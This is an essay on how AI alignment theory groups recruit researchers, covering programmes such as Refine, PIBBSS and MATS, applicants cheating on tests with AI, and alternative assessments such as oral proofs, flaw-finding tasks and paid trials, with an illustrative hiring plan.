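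The first cohort had five participants, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. They spent two weeks studying the philosophy of science and how researchers could know whether an alignment proposal works. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed them with Shimi and wrote them up. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the programme. Kosoy was one of five established researchers who agreed to assess some of the results.

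Refine failed by its own standard, scoring "0/5" according to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from existing ones. One was still developing an idea, another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt they needed more training. The participants had written about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. But Conjecture planned no second cohort, and Shimi had come to doubt that producing new researchers was the right goal.

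Five people are too few to judge the idea. If each participant had a 20% chance of developing a radically new agenda, none of them would do so about a third of the time. Shimi also made this assessment only weeks after the programme ended, and a new agenda could easily take years.

Shimi's explanation for the result was that Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) and rationalists, and its applicants were alike in many ways. He wrote that there was "no way" it would end up with a linguist or a sociologist. Refine had no mathematical requirement and still attracted a uniform group, so dropping a proof test is unlikely to bring in other disciplines unless the employer also advertises elsewhere.

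The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship, which pairs researchers from other fields with alignment mentors, went further in this direction. Its 20 fellows in 2022 included about five philosophers, four people from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three biologists and two economists. The organisers judged that six to ten of them had made interesting progress. They thought the fellowship had made a real difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk before. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey said the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as the alternative.

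These are the organisers' own judgements, with no comparison group, but they are more encouraging than Refine's. The organisers were less happy that the fellows had written up so little by the end. They also attracted few people from the theoretical social sciences, such as law and political theory.

By 2024 the fellows were more senior, and more of their projects involved current machine-learning systems. PIBBSS reported that more research was ready to publish that year, but it also planned to restore some balance between research directions. Matthew Clarke, a fellow who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into separate features. He found that the features did not occur independently of one another. As an outsider, he had tested an assumption that specialists might have taken for granted, though a statistician could have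 done the same.

PIBBSS now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. Its fellowship has more than 73 alumni, and a cohort of about 20 is due to work in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. The fields it considers relevant range from mathematics and physics to linguistics and media studies. Applicants send a CV, a personal statement and optional work samples, then go through several interviews. PIBBSS (2026) mentions no proof test. But the fellowship looks for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers or people with comparable experience, so a beginner who fails ARC's puzzles would probably not get in either.

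In 2026 a newer programme, AFFINE, tried to give people time for conceptual work without expecting results. Its organisers believe that funding and status push newcomers towards problems that produce visible output within months. Thirty participants, most with a background in science or engineering, spent a month teaching each other and discussing the foundations of alignment. Some wanted to work in governance or public communication instead of research. The organisers first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar, then decided it was a benefit and planned to invite such people deliberately. They reported high satisfaction a month later, too soon to know whether anyone had found a better way to frame the problem.

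### Whether the whole field is alike

The field might be varied even if every team were uniform. Six organisations, each with a single way of thinking and an independent 10% chance of success, have the same 47% chance of at least one success as six independent researchers. The field's chance then depends on whether the organisations differ from each other, and to some extent they do. ARC, Timaeus and Kosoy use different mathematics and are pursuing different ideas, while PrincInt recruits from fields that none of them would normally consider.

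MATS tries to maintain this kind of variety. Rocket and colleagues describe its mentors as a "diverse portfolio of research bets", in which the value of adding a mentor depends on who the others are. MATS had about 60 fellows in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, and it worried that it might accidentally steer the whole field. In its winter 2023–24 programme, 52% of the fellows' final presentations included interpretability research, and MATS planned to reduce that share.

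A year later, 87 people applied to be mentors. They wanted 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have 80. Twelve advisers rated the applications. MATS accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, then added some with averages between 5 and 7 to increase the variety of research, partly to counter the advisers' possible biases. It accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied. But MATS chose its advisers from people experienced in work on existential risk from AI, so the research it selected is varied mainly by that community's standards. One reader thought MATS's summary statistics gave little information about the advisers and asked for their names.

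Evidence from the wider field is also mixed. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data study, finds that money and attention are concentrated on a few names, although 2024 was a record year for new organisations. Government funding overtook philanthropy in about 2023, which should make the field less dependent on one large donor's taste. But *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* describes how the community develops and spreads its central ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. So organisations that hire differently may still get people who have absorbed the same assumptions.

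Some disciplines remain at the edge of the field for reasons unrelated to proofs. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on interviews with experts, concludes that the main barrier for researchers who study how people interact with AI is access to knowledge and contacts. One interviewee thought that people in AI safety did not yet accept human studies as a necessary part of evaluation.

Soares's experience seems to count against the monoculture worry. In his experience, each strong newcomer with a vision of how to solve alignment sets off in a new direction. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's research programmes did not speed each other up, and Kosoy's did not overlap with either. Soares had tried several ways to get such people to work together on one direction, and had failed. He thought this was healthy, but it also made him worry about time, because if every path takes 30 years, starting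 more of them does not produce an answer sooner.

Soares was describing people who start research agendas, but most hiring is for people who will work on someone else's. A commenter replied that the founders of a new field tend to draw talented young people into their own view of it, and that serious criticism from a younger generation often takes another 20 or 30 years. Shimi had the same concern about mentors. A field can have a dozen leaders with very different views, each with a team that rarely questions the leader's assumptions.

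The theory groups could make both problems worse by all using the same test. Suppose that four groups each have a screen that an able but slow applicant fails half the time. The applicant fails all four only 6% of the time if the screens differ enough for the results to be independent, but 50% of the time if the groups share one test and its result. Every team then lacks the same kinds of people. Groups that pool their puzzles to study how predictive the puzzles are can avoid this by not looking at the scores until after they have hired.

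## Choosing a test when AI systems can write the proofs

Take-home puzzles are now a weaker test because an AI system can solve them for applicants. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a recorded discussion among mathematicians, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that he could push a button on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and get perfect scores on the IMO. ARC's take-home questions in 2023 were generally easier than IMO problems.

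Setting research problems instead would not help. In early June 2026, the general opinion at a conference on the mathematics of queues was that AI could not yet solve the field's interesting problems. Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell who works in the field, mostly agreed. Harlev (2026) reports in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* that by September, GPT-5.6 had proved a fairly well-known conjecture about queues with several servers in a single attempt. An employer who wrote a test in June based on what experts said AI could not do would have had to replace it by September.

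A much harder result followed in November, when OpenAI released a 111-page proof, written by an unreleased model, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. The exponent describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. With the method taught in school, doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by 8. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.371, which lowers that factor to about 5.2, and many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2, which would make the factor 4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The model proved that the factor can be lowered to about 4.8 but no further.

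### Cheating on a written test

MATS flagged 24 of the 393 people who took its 2026 research-taste test, or 6%, for misusing AI tools. Their average score was 64.2, close to the 64.4 average of the 55 people in the top band and above the 53.2 average of the next band.

This test assessed judgement and included no proofs, so an employer cannot solve the problem by replacing puzzles with essays about research. The comparison has a flaw, though, because the reviewers may have been more suspicious of polished answers. If so, they would have caught mostly high scorers and may have missed people in the lower bands who used AI badly.

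The applicants whose misuse went undetected matter more than the 24 who were flagged. If MATS detected only half of the misuse, and the other 24 applicants scored about as well, most of them would be in the top band and could make up nearly half of its 55 applicants. Streams invited 10 of the 24 flagged applicants to go further and ranked three, which is about how they treated the bottom band. MATS concludes that streams looked past the score when they had evidence of misuse, but streams could not do that for applicants who escaped detection.

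Even a little cheating makes a hard question much less informative. If 5% of suitable applicants and 0.5% of unsuitable ones can solve the olympiad problem, a correct solution multiplies the odds that an applicant is suitable by 10. But if 6% of each group give the problem to an AI system that always solves it, about 10.7% of suitable applicants and 6.5% of unsuitable ones submit a correct solution, and it multiplies the odds by only about 1.7.

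The same amount of cheating has less effect on the easy puzzle that 90% of suitable applicants can solve, lowering its multiplier only from 4.5 to 3.7. Failing it is as bad a sign as before because nobody who cheated fails, but this also means that the puzzle eliminates only honest applicants.

A rule against AI that nobody can enforce is worse than no rule, because an applicant who follows it and solves three problems out of five competes with people who used AI to submit five perfect proofs. Harlev describes a similar problem in publishing, where one mathematician who uses AI to rush out results forces all the others to do the same or lose out on jobs. The employer has to either watch applicants work or let everybody use AI and test something that still depends on the person.

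### What a theorist still has to do

In its April 2026 advert, Timaeus wrote that AI research assistants already produced theoretical calculations, ran experiments and wrote code for it, and that "The primary bottleneck is no longer execution but verification and supervision". It compared the job to supervising graduate students. The researcher has to judge quickly whether somebody else's work is right, find where errors are most likely, and set tasks whose results can be checked. Timaeus said that candidates would stand out if they had supervised students, managed research or shown skill in working with AI assistants. It also favoured theorists with experience in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

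Most applicants for a first research job have never supervised anyone, so an employer who copies this preference will favour older candidates with academic careers. A short test of the same skill would be fairer to beginners.

ARC is "tentatively" accepting expressions of interest from engineers who would automate its research with AI, but it has no timeline for hiring any.

Some people think AI mathematics will help alignment theory more than it helps any other approach to safety. In an online discussion in 2026, one participant predicted that AI would be close to superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, well before it could do AI research unaided. For a while, researchers could then prove things about AI systems faster than developers could make those systems more capable. Developers can improve a model by trying many things and keeping whatever works, but safety may require something that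 works every time, and a proof is much more useful for that. On this view, the field mainly lacks precise specifications to prove things about and organisations that can turn a very large computing budget into useful theorems.

Others replied that the bottleneck comes before the proofs. One of them could think of almost no well-defined mathematical problem whose solution would help much with advanced AI, and believed nobody knows a systematic way to turn a philosophical or scientific problem into a mathematical one. Another wrote that alignment needs better conceptual insight more than further guarantees. The first participant mostly accepted this, but answered that AI-written proofs also speed up conceptual work, because people can find out in minutes what a proposed definition implies.

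ARC's history supports both sides. A system that could have proved Neyman's theorem would have saved ARC the time it spent on a definition that probably nothing can satisfy. But somebody at ARC had to write that definition, and after five years nobody has written one for the original question about the diamond and the camera. An employer should therefore give more weight to formalisation than it did when proofs were harder to produce. This advice might not last. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect mathematicians to keep choosing and formulating questions even if AI does the proving, but they allow that AI may eventually be better at this too.

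Mathematicians have similarly been arguing about what proofs are for. In September, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, himself included, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign that understanding had advanced, because it required new insight, and other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the solution until students could learn it. If solutions arrive faster than anyone can absorb them, they no longer show how much people understand.

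Employers used proof tests as a proxy for understanding, because a person who could write a proof usually understood the mathematics.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two objections. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal, but points out that mathematicians built the institutions that count papers, and finds it strange to blame machines for being good at producing papers. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that understanding is always partial. He says mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand, so a computer-checked proof gives them one more tool.

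Nguyen has a point about tools, but someone still has to notice what a tool is good for. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the matrix paper contained a second major result that no one at OpenAI had noticed. Two outside mathematicians recognised it after publication. While proving its theorem, the AI had shown that checking whether all the items in a list are different takes more than a fixed number of steps per item, in a model of computation where researchers had been looking for such a bound since the 1970s. Kontorovich describes another case, in which GPT disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and within about a week people had used its ideas to settle a seemingly unrelated problem about sums and products.

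Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, says the more than 700 papers OpenAI released in October contained tremendous ideas but were atrociously written, and that a few were wrong. People now have to work out what is in them and where it leads, and Calegari wants departments to reward this kind of work when they hire. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, did it for the faster matrix multiplication method within four weeks of its release. Harlev advises hiring committees to say in the advert which activities they still value, without waiting for the whole profession to agree, and then to give those activities weight.

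### Does checking a machine's proof take mathematical maturity?

If an AI system writes its proof in ordinary mathematical prose, someone has to read it. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) describes such proofs as often cryptic and poorly motivated, with elaborate calculations and needless complications, even when they are correct and contain new ideas. Working through one may be easier than solving the problem from scratch, but it can take a very long time. Harlev obtained and verified an AI proof of another open problem about queues, then spent three more weeks working with an adviser to find the idea that made the argument flow naturally.

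This kind of reading requires mathematical maturity, and a long proof in a specialised area may also require research-level knowledge of that area. Lean removes much of this burden because it checks every step, but it can't check whether the statement it has verified is the one people care about.

In the matrix result, for example, OpenAI's main theorem covers methods that use division, while the Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Maier explains that this difference is small because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing the divisions does not change the exponent, at least over infinite number systems. A reader who did not notice the difference, or did not know Strassen's result, would have misunderstood what the computer had checked.

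An outside group, Go Check Yourself, then checked the work more thoroughly. It rebuilt all 592 modules of the Lean proof and ran them through two separate checking programs, both of which accepted the proof (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). OpenAI had formalised the bound on checking lists for a special type of network but not for ordinary circuits, and the group proved in Lean that any ordinary circuit for the task can be translated into a network of that type. It also proved that small circuits for the task exist. Otherwise, a theorem that every such circuit is large could be true merely because there were none.

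The same problem can arise in alignment theory. Suppose an AI system proves, in Lean, that every agent meeting five conditions will let people switch it off. If no agent can meet all five, the theorem is correct but useless. A careful reader asks for an example of an agent that meets them, then asks whether it resembles anything a developer might build. Asking for an example takes mathematical maturity, and judging it takes some knowledge of AI, but a strong undergraduate could do both. Finding one may be much harder, though the reader can now ask an AI system to look.

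### Six tests compared

Employers can test for these skills in at least six ways. The costs in the table are rough estimates, except for Dovetail's fees and pay and ARC's prize money.

| Test | What it measures | Cost | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised oral proof | Understanding of an argument; mathematical maturity | 1 to 2 staff hours per applicant | Rewards quick, confident talkers |
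| Finding the flaw in a machine-written argument | Verification | About 40 staff minutes per applicant, plus time to write the arguments | Says little about having ideas |
| Formalising a vague idea | Choice of definitions | 1 to 2 staff hours per applicant | Markers disagree; AI can supply the first draft |
| Research proposal | Choice of questions; planning | £200 and about 4 staff hours per applicant | AI can write it if nobody discusses it with the applicant |
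| Open contest | Original ideas on one problem | $70,000 for eight prizes in an early round of ARC's contest, plus judging | Favours people with free time; attracts machine-written entries |
| Trial period | The job itself, over weeks | About £12,000 for ten weeks at Dovetail's rate, plus supervision | Excludes people who cannot leave a job |

**A supervised oral proof** is the closest replacement for take-home puzzles. Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematics departments to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examination and joint work, and to stop treating papers alone as decisive. An employer can send the problem a day in advance and let applicants get help from anyone or anything, because the conversation tests whether they understand the solution. Seeing the problem early also helps people who think slowly or panic when given a new problem in front of a stranger.

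An interviewer learns most from the follow-up questions. Suppose an applicant explains the fixed point proof with the blue and green dots. The interviewer removes the two endpoints of [0,1] and asks what goes wrong. The function *f*(*x*) = *x*/2 now has no fixed point, because 0 was the only one. Every dot is green, because *f*(*x*) is always less than *x*, so the proof fails at its first step, which needs a blue dot at 0. An applicant who has memorised a machine's proof will probably struggle to explain this.

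On a video call, an applicant could still read answers from a second screen. This is hard to do smoothly while drawing a picture and answering interruptions, but a group should hold at least one session in person before making an expensive decision. The interviews should also be structured.

**Finding a flaw** tests the skill that Timaeus says it lacks most. Marking is quick because the employer knows the answer in advance. An applicant might get this argument: "For every question, there is a point in training after which the model always answers that question correctly. Take the latest of these points. After it, the model answers every question correctly."

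The mistake is in the second sentence, because if there are infinitely many questions, there may be no latest point at which the model masters one. For example, if the model masters question *k* at step *k*, there is always a question it has not yet mastered. A good applicant repairs the argument by assuming that there are only finitely many questions. A better one adds that this holds for a real model, because it accepts inputs of limited length, but that there are so many possible inputs that the model might never reach the latest point in practice.

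Some of the arguments should be sound, or applicants will learn to object to everything. One sound argument is "Two monitors each miss at most 1% of harmful outputs, so at most 1% get past both." Applicants who know that safety measures often fail together may object that the monitors are not independent, but the conclusion holds whether or not they are. Independence would be needed only for the much stronger claim that at most 0.01% get past both.

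An AI system can find flaws like these too, so the test needs supervision. The test may also miss people who are good at coming up with ideas but careless about checking them. They could be valuable in a larger team, but in a group of three someone else would have to check all their work.

**Formalising a vague idea** tests something closest to the skill that may now be scarcest. An applicant might have to say exactly what it means for a monitor to be reliable. "It flags every harmful output" is too weak, since a monitor that flags everything satisfies it. "It flags at least 99% of harmful outputs and at most 1% of harmless ones" is also too weak when harmful outputs are rare. If one output in a million is harmful, a monitor that just meets this standard raises about 10,000 false alarms for each real case it catches, and people will soon stop reading the alarms.

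Employers can reasonably allow AI in this test if they give every applicant the same system and record how each one uses it. The system will suggest several plausible definitions within seconds, so the markers can look at which ones the applicant rejected and why. Before each hiring round, someone should give the task to the best available system with no human help. If its answer would get top marks, the markers need a harder task or should grade only the discussion afterwards.

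**A research proposal** covers more of the job. Dovetail's takes six to ten hours and starts from a joint conversation, which is a good safeguard because the interviewers have already seen how the applicant thinks. But in the process it described for 2026, Dovetail decides after reading the proposal, without the discussion it held in 2025, and MATS's experience suggests that a well-written document is no longer strong evidence by itself. An hour of questions about what the applicant tried and abandoned would be worth the time.

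Applicants who have already published can be judged on their papers instead. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, recommends a practice common in Europe, where applicants attach their three best papers to a research statement and the committee reads them. A fourth paper wouldn't help, so applicants have no reason to rush out machine-written ones. This would suit a post like Kosoy's at ALTER, which required a research record. It doesn't help beginners, and 200 applicants would send 600 papers, so a small group could ask for them only from a shortlist.

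**An open contest** lets people show what they can do without applying. ARC's 2022 prize for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) was one such contest, and the judges could manage the entries because they had a fixed test for identifying bad proposals.

The same contest would be much harder to run now. If it drew 1,000 machine-written entries and a judge needed 20 minutes for each, reading them would take more than 300 hours. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, told Quanta Magazine's audience that he did not intend to check the AI-generated proofs that strangers send him. Organisers could limit each person to one entry and require them to include the best counterexample they have found to it. They should also decide whether they want to find ideas or staff, because a good strategy for ELK is just as useful if a machine thought of it, but is then weak evidence of the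 submitter's ability.

**A trial period** is the most informative of the six and by far the most expensive. Ten weeks of full-time work, the usual length of a visit to ARC, costs £12,000 at Dovetail's rate of £30 an hour. Even that is short for theory, because Dovetail's newcomers need six weeks to get oriented, which would leave only four for research. Big results usually take longer than the whole Dovetail fellowship, so Dovetail asks for a write-up of some kind instead. It also allows half-time work, which helps applicants who have another job or are studying.

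### An illustrative selection plan

Suppose a group of four theorists has one post to fill and expects 200 applicants. The new hire will look for better definitions of what it means to estimate rare failures, and will supervise AI systems that try to prove theorems about them. The group does not need someone who can prove a hard theorem unaided. The figures below are invented, except for the rates of pay, which follow Dovetail's.

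| Stage | Applicants | Staff hours | Payments to applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written application | 200 | 17 | none |
| Call about two short arguments | 60 | 40 | none |
| Half-day session | 15 | 38 | £1,500 |
| Research proposal | 5 | 20 | £1,000 |
| Ten-week trial | 2 | 40 | £24,000 |
| Total | | 155 | £26,500 |

The advert lists the skills the group will test and when applicants may use AI. It also links to ungraded practice problems with solutions, so people who underrate their mathematical ability can find out in private that they are good enough to apply.

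Applicants send a CV and one page about a mistake they once found in an argument, their own or someone else's. They may well have used AI to polish the page, so the group uses it mainly as something to ask about later. The group spends only five minutes on each application, and this stage will probably lose more able people than any other. It therefore picks 55 applicants on merit and five at random from the rest. If one of those five does well later, that suggests the group is misjudging applications, although measuring the problem properly would take many rounds.

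Each of the 60 applicants gets one flawed argument and one sound one in a 30-minute video call. The interviewer, who hasn't seen the applicant's CV, records whether the applicant found the flaw, gave a counterexample, repaired the flawed argument and accepted the sound one. The interviewer then spends ten minutes writing notes. Applicants can ask for more time or for the arguments in writing.

The best 15 candidates come in person for a session of nearly three hours and receive £100 each. They spend 45 minutes explaining a proof they received the day before, while two members of the group change its assumptions. They then have 90 minutes alone with the group's AI system to write a precise definition of a vague concept, followed by a 30-minute discussion. The two interviewers grade separately before comparing notes.

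Five people then each write a proposal. They spend about eight hours on it and can use any help they like as long as they describe it, and the group pays them £200 each. Two researchers read every proposal and question its writer for an hour, including about what would show that the project was a mistake. One colleague who dislikes the group's usual approach also reads the proposals, so that the group doesn't just choose people who agree with it.

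Two candidates start a paid trial, either full-time or half-time over 20 weeks. The group tells both at the start that there is one post and that it may go to neither. A supervisor meets each candidate for an hour twice a week. At the end, the group looks at whether each candidate dropped a definition that had stopped working, caught errors in the AI system's output, and wrote something the other researchers could use. A new theorem counts for little unless the candidate also chose the statement and can explain why it matters, because the group's AI system might have proved it for anyone who asked.
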